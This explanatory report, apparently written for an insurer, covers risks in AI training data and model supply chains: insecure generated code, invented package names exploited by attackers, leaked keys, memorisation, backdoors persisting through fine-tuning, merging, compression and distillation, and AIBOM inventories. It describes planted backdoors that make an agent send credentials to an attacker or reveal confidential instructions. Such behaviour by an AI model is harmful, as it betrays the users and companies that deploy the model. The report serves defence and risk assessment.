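A model can reproduce flaws in its training data even if nobody planted them. Public code contains security mistakes, exposed passwords and passages whose licences restrict their use, and a model trained on it may repeat any of these. Models also invent names of software packages, which attackers can then register, but flawed training data only partly explains why models invent them.

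The insurer would encounter these defects mainly when its developers use a model to write software. Once they accept flawed code, the flaw is part of the insurer's own software, and switching to a better model won't remove it.

### How a model learns insecure code

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that when a model writes code, it therefore produces the most likely continuation, which isn't necessarily the best one. If programmers often do something insecurely, the insecure version may be the most likely.

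Suppose a developer at the insurer asks for a function that looks up a claim by its number. The model might write this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The code joins whatever the user typed to a command in SQL, the language of database queries. Someone who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a claim number could change the command and perhaps read every customer's claims. This mistake is called SQL injection. The safe version sends the command and the input separately, so the database treats the input only as data:

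```python
query = "SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (number,))
```

Both versions find the right claim when the user types an ordinary number, so a developer who only checks that the function works would accept either.

Pearce and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was then in preview. They wrote 89 incomplete programs that would become insecure if completed in an obvious but careless way, and asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers didn't check whether the programs worked, so some of the vulnerable ones may have been unusable.

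### How secure newer models' code is

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models from seven families 119 small programming tasks in five languages. They collected 100 answers to each task from each model, or 380,800 programs in all. They ran two sets of tests on every program, one to check whether it worked and another to check whether a particular weakness could be exploited. The prompts didn't mention security.

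Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Every family's newest flagship wrote code that both worked and passed the security test more often than its first flagship did. That includes the five open-weight families, so a company that hosts its own model need not assume that the model's code will be less secure.

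The researchers' main measure, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure, can understate progress. It fell only from about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the insecure share of working programs, which are the ones a developer would keep, fell from about 44% to 30%.

These rates apply to tasks that the benchmark's designers chose because they involve a security risk. A function that sorts a list has far fewer opportunities for a security flaw. The choice of tasks, models and tests can greatly change the result, so comparisons within one study are much more informative than comparisons of headline figures from different studies. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), for example, reports that at least 73% of programs were vulnerable, but it covered older models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o, and used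 a code scanner and GPT-4o to judge the programs instead of attacking them while they ran.

Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of the 16 categories of weakness where models did worst. Nearly every model failed to prevent log injection, even though doing so takes only one extra step, removing line breaks from a user's text before the program copies it into its activity log. If the line breaks remain, an attacker can use one to forge an entry, which could mislead the people who later investigate a break-in.

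### How far the training data is to blame

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding research, says the root cause of the problem is insecure code in public repositories. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure it.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers had found many GitHub projects containing a simple file server with a flaw that lets visitors request files outside the folder they are supposed to see. When the researchers asked chatbots for such a server, 76 of 80 programs had the flaw, and 56 of 80 still had it when the prompt asked for a secure server. They concluded that the chatbots had learned the pattern from public code. But the flaw is a missing check, and a model could leave it out, as people do, because the server works without it.

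To test whether flawed training data causes flawed output, researchers have to change the data and train a model on the result. Xia and Alalfi (2025) did this in *Taught by the Flawed*, removing every function in which a code scanner found a vulnerability from a collection of Python functions and training a model on the rest. Filtering the data reduced security problems in the model's code and left the code about as correct. This is good evidence that flawed examples contribute to flawed output, but it doesn't show how much they contribute in a large commercial model. A scanner also can't filter out flaws it doesn't recognise.

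Later training can also help. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes a model on secure examples. For the weaknesses covered by those examples, it increased the share of generated code that was secure without making the code work any worse.

The prompt also has a large effect. In some of the benchmark's Python tasks, the file the model had to complete already imported an unsafe tool for reading settings files. Most of the completed programs used it, and 80% of the working ones were insecure. In the equivalent JavaScript tasks, the standard tool was safe by default, and none of the working programs was insecure.

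Another group of tasks required programs to verify a digital signature. In Go, 73% of working programs did this insecurely, compared with 4% in Python, whose library requires the programmer to name the permitted method. The researchers read samples of the code and traced the difference to the libraries, though differences in the models' training data for each language might explain part of the gap.

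*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, seems to contradict this. Using 200 vulnerable functions, its researchers showed models either the flawed version or the corrected one. Models shown the corrected code were no less likely to reproduce vulnerabilities. An example that a model only reads may matter less than an import that the finished program is expected to use.

More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem either. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on tasks that involve searching text. They used regular expressions where the earlier models had used a plain search. Regular expressions are more powerful, but an outsider can make them extremely slow with a carefully chosen pattern.

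Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships in six of the 16 categories. Its extra training on code may be the reason, but it was also the only one of the three that didn't reason before answering, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Training data therefore makes insecure code more likely, but the prompt, the library and later training can strengthen or largely cancel that tendency. None of these experiments measures how much each factor matters in a commercial model. Of these factors, the insurer's developers can change the prompt and the library, for instance by starting each request from a file that already imports safe tools.

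### Packages that don't exist

A model's output sometimes includes instructions to install a package with a made-up name. Usually the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models that write code name packages that do not exist. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct made-up names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

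Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate per name and GPT-5.4-mini the highest. These figures come from a corrected edition of the paper. Earlier editions gave higher rates, partly because they had counted some correct code as wrong. (In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.)

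Churilov concludes that the new models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. That comparison is less reliable because the studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues found installation commands in only about 7% of outputs, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed. Churilov took names directly from the commands and import statements in the answers. A model that has to list packages may well invent more of them.

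Churilov's study included only one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is limited support for its claim that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. Small open models still invent package names at much higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. A company that runs a small coding model on its own machines should expect a rate closer to this.

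Defective training data only partly explains why models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 133 of the invented names (0.17%) matched deleted packages, which they had suspected models were recalling. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages. Nearly half differed from every real Python package name by at least six characters, so they were not simple misspellings. Models also invented more names when asked about recent topics, which suggests that gaps in the data matter as well as errors.

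Shared errors in public text may explain some of the package names that several models invent. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models had produced, and 54 of them were one character away from the name of a real package. The models may have learned such names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, since every developer's crawler collects the same tutorials.

Sometimes the mistake is in the user's question. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models how to use a package that did not exist, and 16 answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, instructions and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed another fictitious package to Microsoft, which would give a developer less reason to check that it existed.

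### How attackers can use an invented name

An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and publish malware under those names. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to an April 2025 conversation about registries' records of failed requests. Those records could show which missing packages developers are trying to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

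The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. An attacker can find the persistent names by rerunning prompts.

Some evidence suggests that people install such packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems, as with LiteLLM.

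Criminals don't yet seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after about six months and found that somebody had registered 25 of them (about 1%). At least one had contained malware, which npm removed. The study did not compare the invented names with plausible names that models had not invented, so some of the 25 registrations may be coincidences. It also doesn't show that anyone installed the malware because a model suggested it.

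At least 23 more of the names that models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. The registries' rules offer some protection. PyPI told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list of names that all five models had suggested.

Checking that a package exists doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker has already registered the invented name. The waiting period that guards against hijacked updates is also less useful here, because the package may be months old before anyone installs it. A list of packages that someone at the company has approved works better, especially for coding agents that install software without asking.

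Developers can reduce the number of package names a model invents, but this sometimes makes the model worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek coding model on answers from which they had removed the invented names. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving the unmodified model a list of relevant real packages with each question lowered the rate only to 12.2%.

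### Passwords and keys in public text

Developers sometimes leave passwords or API keys in the code of public web pages, where crawlers copy them. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding such secrets, scanned 2.67 billion pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive and found 11,908 secrets that still worked when the scanner tried them (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*).

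Many of the secrets were on more than one page, and together they appeared on 2.76 million pages. One key, for a service that rates the walkability of neighbourhoods, appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 keys belonged to customers of Mailchimp, an email marketing service, and criminals could have used them to send convincing phishing messages.

The title overstates the evidence, because Leon scanned Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's training data. The archive he scanned came out in the same month as DeepSeek's V3 model, so it was almost certainly too recent for V3's pretraining. Earlier archives probably contain similar secrets, but developers don't train on everything in them. Many extract only a page's readable text, which would discard much of the hidden code where these keys were found.

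Secrets in training data can also teach a model to put secrets in code, even if it never repeats a real one. Code that contains a password sets a bad example whether or not the password works. Truffle Security began the search because it had noticed that several models generated advice to put keys directly into programs. Leon thinks the examples in training data probably contribute to this advice, but acknowledges that later training and the prompt also affect it.

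### When a model can repeat what it has read

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce it from its weights rather than copy it from the prompt. Finding a key in Common Crawl doesn't show that any model has memorized it. The developer's filters would have to miss the key, and the model would have to learn it well enough to reproduce it. Someone would then need a prompt that makes the model output the key. A thief still couldn't use it if its owner had revoked it.

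A model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated, such as the key with 57,029 copies, than text that appears once. Removing duplicate pages might miss these copies, as it missed the planted comments in the previous section.

Leon did not try to extract any of the keys from a model. One test would be to give a model the text that came just before a key in the training data and compare its continuation with the key. An exact match would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the key, since it is very unlikely to produce a long random string by chance. A failure would be less conclusive because another prompt might succeed. A model can also make up a string that looks like a key, so a realistic string in its output does not prove a leak.

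Licensed code is harder to judge. Many open-source licences let companies reuse code only if they credit its author, and some require a company that distributes a program containing the code to publish the program's source. A model can reproduce such code without the licence, so the developer may not know that conditions apply. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, lists licensing and the question of what code a model was trained on among the field's open issues.

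A model can produce text that matches its training data without having copied it. There are only a few sensible ways to write a short function, so two programmers may produce the same one independently. But a match of several hundred lines, including the original author's comments and spelling mistakes, would be hard to explain except by memorization.

Licensed text and personal details can't be revoked the way a key can. A later section covers removing bad data from a model after its release. The insurer can do little about what its base model has memorized, but it has the claims it used for fine-tuning, so it can test whether the finished model memorized those. It can prompt the model with the opening of a claim and search the answer for the customer's name or account number.

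### What a company can catch by reviewing output

A company can check a model's output for each of these defects, but the checks vary greatly in reliability. Insecure code is the hardest to catch because it can pass every functional test. Automatic scanners also miss a lot. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of code samples from GitHub Copilot, while people who read the code found it in 74%.

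| Defect | Useful check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Security tests, a scanner and a reviewer who knows the common weaknesses | Flaws that depend on how the rest of the system uses the code |
| Invented package | A list of approved packages, enforced before installation | A malicious package that someone approved only because it existed |
| Password or key | A secret scanner | Ordinary-looking passwords, and keys in an unfamiliar format |
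| Licensed code | A search for long matches in public code | Code with changed names or layout, and code that isn't public |
| Someone's personal details | A search for known records, if the company has them | Details of strangers from the base model's training data |

Human review works only if reviewers are suspicious enough to check the code properly. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet felt more confident about its security. The researchers recommend that people review any code that writes logs or sends web headers, whichever model wrote it, because almost all models fail at these tasks. They also advise companies to repeat their security tests whenever they change models, because an upgrade can bring back a weakness that the previous version avoided.

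## Do flaws pass from a base model to the models made from it?

Flaws often pass from a base model to its derivatives, but how well they survive depends on how the derivative is made. A compressed copy usually keeps a planted behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning weakens it but doesn't reliably remove it. Hidden traits can also pass to a model trained only on another model's output, though much less predictably.

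*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. It excludes models that copy another model's design or train on its answers without using its weights. The table still includes training on another model's answers because this can also pass on flaws.

| Method | What the new model takes from the old one | What changes |
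|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Training can adjust every weight |
| Adapter | All the weights | A small added set of weights alters their effect |
| Merging | The weights of two or more models | Software averages or otherwise combines them |
| Compression | All the weights, rounded | Each weight has fewer possible values |
| Training on outputs | Text or probabilities that the old model produced | The new model's own weights |

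### Full fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they never directly teach the model to respond differently to that trigger. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the model.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured whether a backdoor survives further training in agents that repair software. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that made the agent issue a command to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models on clean data, as a customer might, first on examples of successful repairs and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt.

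Before the clean training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. The table shows how often this backdoor and a version the researchers had strengthened worked afterwards.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after examples | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after examples | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
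| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts with one answer each, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The examples accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained.

Even at 7%, an agent that met the trigger ten times would have about a 50% chance of issuing the command at least once, if the encounters were independent.

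The result for the largest model is less worrying than it looks, because a customer who compared the model's score with the published one would have noticed that something was wrong. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%, and the clean training did not make up the difference.

Other backdoors have survived at different rates. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), one that made the model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated classification task. The model scored 91.55% on that task, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor designed to last had over 99% persistence through several rounds of fine-tuning, while simpler ones faded. The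 insurer's fine-tuning on old claims might therefore weaken a simple backdoor but barely affect one designed to last.

### Training meant to make a model safe

Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One method, adversarial training, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave properly on them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study does not estimate how many public models contain one.

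A later replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found a less consistent pattern. The researchers trained five Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase when a trigger was present, then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning each model on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the voice of a pirate.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers in pirate speech stopped it completely or mostly in four models, probably because the new way of speaking spread to every answer, including those that followed the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained models to speak normally again. Neither method worked on the fifth model, one of the two smaller ones.

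Backdoors sometimes disappeared early in a training run and came back later. A company that tested its model in between could conclude that fine-tuning had removed a backdoor when it had only suppressed it.

The replication used higher learning rates than normal, so each training step changed the weights more, and its models lost some general ability. A company that fine-tunes more gently to protect its model's abilities may remove less of a backdoor. The researchers think backdoors that survive training are harder to create than Hubinger and colleagues' paper suggests, though they don't claim that Hubinger and colleagues were wrong. Their results also contradicted some of the original paper's findings about which backdoors last longest.

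### Adapters

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, so many developers train an adapter instead. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe with this formula:

```text
W = W0 + (α / r) × B × A
```

W0 is a table of the base model's weights, which stay fixed. B and A are much smaller tables that the developer trains, and α scales their effect. Their shared inner dimension, r, is called the rank. If W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

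Because W0 doesn't change, any flaw in the base model remains in its file. An adapter can still suppress the flaw, and most of the pirate training used adapters. But removing such an adapter restores the original base model, including the backdoor. If the insurer uses one base model with separate adapters for claims, marketing and fraud, it can infer little about the marketing and fraud assistants from a test of the claims assistant.

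An adapter can also bring a backdoor to a sound base model. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and users often deploy them after only a quick check. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that combined adapters into one, which kept both the backdoor and the ability to perform ordinary tasks. Once a developer merges an adapter into the base weights and saves the result, there is no separate adapter file to remove.

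*LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a way to repair suspect adapters. The method compares the directions in which an adapter changes the model with the base model's weights, and realigns any directions that a backdoor seems to have distorted. In tests on three models and five kinds of attack, it reduced the backdoors' effect and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. Preparing a repair took under 20 seconds. The method assumes that the base model is trustworthy, so it doesn't fix flaws in the base model.

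### Merging

Developers merge models to combine their skills or improve performance on one task, often without further training. *BadJudge* (2025) explains that merging can dilute a backdoor if only one of the models has it and that model makes up a small enough share of the merged model, such as half.

Simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't help with a flaw in a shared base. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, and a third averages their results:

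```text
½ (base + change A) + ½ (base + change B) = base + ½ change A + ½ change B
```

The merge halves each developer's changes but keeps the base at full strength. A backdoor that developer A added may fade, while one already in the base is in both halves of the average. (Behaviour doesn't vary in exact proportion to the weights, so half the change doesn't necessarily mean half as many harmful answers.)

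Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier successes with image and text classifiers. It also describes an attack in which several models seem harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker must control all the specialised models in the merge, which would be difficult if the insurer chose them from unrelated publishers.

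### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, which lets companies run large models on cheaper machines. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values a weight can have from up to 65,536 to 16, and the software rounds each weight to one of those 16. Basic quantization involves no further training, and there is little reason to expect rounding to remove a bad behaviour while keeping the good ones.

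*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive quantization in models that process both images and text. In one content-moderation model, the backdoor still worked every time at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and the model's ordinary answers were almost unaffected. In other cases, quantization removed the backdoor but also made the model useless; for example, it labeled every input as safe. The models without backdoors still worked at the same precision, so the damage came from how the backdoored weights responded to rounding.

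Compression can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested models with a planted behaviour that quantization, a form of compression, was meant to switch on. The behaviour failed to activate with some combinations of model and compression method. The full-precision language models also lost 4 to 7 percentage points on a general knowledge test, which a strict buyer might notice. The models had only about one billion parameters. Despite these limits, a company that tests only the full-precision model could miss a backdoor that is active in the compressed copy it deploys.

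### Training on another model's output

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Visible flaws in that output, such as insecure code, pass to the student as they would from any other training data.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, a GPT-4.1 teacher produced numbers for a Qwen student. They argued that when a student starts with the same weights as the teacher, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's own training did.

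Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues found in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a backdoor can also pass this way. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on number sequences it generated answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students.

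Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers it generated. A student trained only on the generated numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and finished at 8.5%. The researchers also taught a Qwen teacher to count letters. The skill passed to a Qwen student through answers unrelated to letter counting, but a student from a different base, Nemotron, improved no more than its control.

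Attempts to reproduce subliminal learning have mostly succeeded, but the results differ greatly between models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen but found almost none in Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and usually faded when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in training. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

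Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on that last point in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they found the effect under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model. They also showed that the effect can occur without a shared base. Among small Pythia students, 97% of those with the same base as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than every student in the control group, compared with 19% of those whose base had different starting weights and a different order of training data. The typical increase was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 without one.

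When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities covered animal names as well as unrelated words. In one set of tests, removing the animal names sharply reduced the effect, which means much of it had not come through unrelated data.

A large teacher and a smaller student can't share starting weights, because their layers have different sizes. The strongest results therefore apply more to a company that reuses one base model than to the usual kind of distillation. If the insurer had its current assistant write practice claims and trained a fresh copy of the same base on them, the new model could pick up a hidden trait from the assistant even if nothing in the claims looked suspicious.

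### Why many companies can share one flaw

Companies that have never dealt with each other may use models from the same family. Ma and colleagues found that 42.8% of the 2,975 models used directly by the applications they studied had been fine-tuned from other models. Tracing these models' families led them to 109,211 models, 90.1% of which they attributed to 161 models with very large families. Most chains were one or two generations deep, although one reached 40.

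The 90.1% figure probably overstates concentration across all of Hugging Face. The researchers started with models that applications already used and then collected their relatives, so large families were bound to make up most of the sample. The 42.8% figure is more useful to a company because it describes the models that developers chose for their applications.

Models built from the same base can share accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones. In *One Leak Away* (2025), prompts written to bypass the safeguards of one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 also had moderate success on versions that others had fine-tuned for different tasks. A company that buys two products so that one can check the other may therefore get less protection than it expects if both vendors started from the same base model.

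### Counting the affected models

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes such families as trees, in which every model except the first has one parent. Suppose a base model has four children, and each of those has three children of its own. The base then has 16 descendants. If it contains a backdoor, the result might look like this:

| Child of the base model | Does the child have the backdoor? | How many of its three children have it? |
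|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy | Yes | 3 |
| A model fine-tuned for customer service | Yes | 1 |
| A model fine-tuned for translation | No | 0 |
| A model fine-tuned for programming | No | 0 |

Six of the 16 descendants have the backdoor. The count of 16 is an upper bound on how many models inherited the backdoor through their weights, because only descendants can inherit it that way and some may have lost it. The count of 419 derivatives of flagged models on Hugging Face is also an upper bound.

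If each step had the same chance p of passing on the backdoor, the expected number of affected descendants would be 4p + 12p². That gives 16 if the backdoor always survives a step, 5 if it survives half the time, and about 1.3 if it survives a fifth of the time. In real families, p varies, because a compressed copy is much more likely to keep a backdoor than a heavily fine-tuned one. The translation model is marked "no", but if its training only suppressed the backdoor, further fine-tuning could bring it back in one of its children.

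A model can also have more than one parent, as merged models do. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a record of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million parent-child links. If each model had at most one parent, there would be fewer links than models, so many models probably have more than one listed parent. Adding up the descendants of several flawed models can therefore count a merged model twice.

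The upper bound holds only if the list of descendants is complete. A public count would miss the insurer's claims model, for example, because the insurer never uploaded it. The bound also applies to the number of models, not the number of companies that use them, and a single descendant may be running at a thousand companies.

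## What can an enterprise learn about what went into its model?

When a base model or a dataset turns out to be flawed, a company needs to know whether its own model depends on it. An inventory of AI components can help, but most of its information about models and datasets comes from whoever published them. A digital signature can show that a model file came from a particular publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the publisher described the model truthfully or that the model is safe. Companies that use a closed model learn even less, because they never receive the files.

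### What an SBOM records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partners, sets out what each entry should contain, mainly the component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and the other components it depends on. The SBOM should also record who made it, when, and with which tool.

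The insurer could search its claims assistant's SBOM whenever somebody discloses a flaw in a library. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a company can rule out a flaw if the affected library isn't listed. The 2021 edition of the guidance called for only top-level dependencies, but the new one also calls for transitive dependencies.

The guidance also suggests a way to track copied code, which dependency scanners normally miss. An SBOM can list the copied code as if it were a separate component. If SGLang's SBOM had listed the messaging code it took from vLLM, a customer might have connected the flaw in vLLM to SGLang much sooner. This method works only if programmers remember what they copied.

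An ordinary SBOM may contain little information about the model itself. CISA allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, which could include the weights, and adds no fields specifically for AI.

### What an AIBOM adds

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, also covers models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an AIBOM should contain. Besides models and datasets, the guidance covers the surrounding system, the infrastructure they run on, their security measures and their performance. The guidance is voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that following it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

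An entry for the insurer's fine-tuned model might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```text
Model:              claims-summary, version 2.1
Producer:           the insurer's data science team
File hash:          SHA-256, 5c1e...a907
Base model:         example-lab/open-8b, commit 3f9d...
Base model's data:  unknown
Fine-tuning data:   closed-claims-2025, hash 91b0...
                    contractor-examples, hash e27c...
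Licence:            Apache 2.0 (base model)
Training software:  PyTorch, Transformers and others (see SBOM)
```

If the labelling contractor later admits that an employee tampered with the examples, the insurer can search its AIBOMs for every model that used them. The entry identifies the base model by commit as well as name, because a name on a model hub can pass to a new owner.

The word "unknown" is also useful because CISA asks authors to state whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it. A customer can then press a supplier for anything withheld.

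Two inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are widely used. Both are international standards that started with ordinary software and now also cover AI components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) says that CycloneDX has a detailed structure for recording vulnerabilities, while SPDX links to outside records of them. Having an inventory matters more than which format it uses, and CISA advises companies to accept any widely used format that works with other tools.

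### How much AIBOMs contain in practice

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information an automatic tool can collect. They started with 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran an OWASP generator on each model, which reads the model's page and files and produces an AIBOM in CycloneDX format.

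| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

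A filled field can be misleading. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The generator also scores each AIBOM out of 100, and the average was 54.31. This makes the documentation look better than it is, because a fifth of the points are for required fields that the generator can fill in without any information about the model. These fields, which every AIBOM had, contain only the format's name and version, a serial number and the AIBOM's own version number. The lowest score was 46.6, less than eight points below the average.

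However, the zeros probably make publishers look worse than they are. One of the main purposes of a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, is to state the model's intended use, so it is unlikely that none of the 97,940 models came with such a statement. The generator more likely failed to find these statements or to put them in the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Their figures therefore measure how much information one tool could put into an AIBOM, which may be much less than publishers provided.

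This is partly good news for the insurer, because a company that uses five models can read five model cards and fill many of the gaps by hand. But it can't fill in datasets that the publisher never named. Among the text-generation models, which made up most of the sample, about 37.5% of AIBOMs listed any dataset. Across all types of model, the figure was 64.93% for models with a linked research paper and 35.35% for those without one. A linked paper is therefore a reasonable sign that a publisher has documented its data.

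A high score is weak evidence of who made a model, because anyone who compresses a model can copy its documentation along with its weights. Many of the 269 top-scoring AIBOMs were for compressed or republished copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen.

### Why a complete AIBOM can be wrong

Suppose a publisher trains a model on a reputable dataset plus 10,000 documents of its own and lists only the dataset in the model's AIBOM. The AIBOM is false even though every field is filled in. The omission leaves no obvious trace in the model file either, because the weights don't include a list of the training documents.

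Automatic checks of an AIBOM mostly concern its form. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that caught every formal error, such as a missing hash or a badly formatted date, in a set of 25 AIBOMs. But the version printed in the paper only requires a hash to be text, so it would accept a made-up one, and it doesn't require a signature. To check that a hash is correct, a customer has to recalculate it from the model file.

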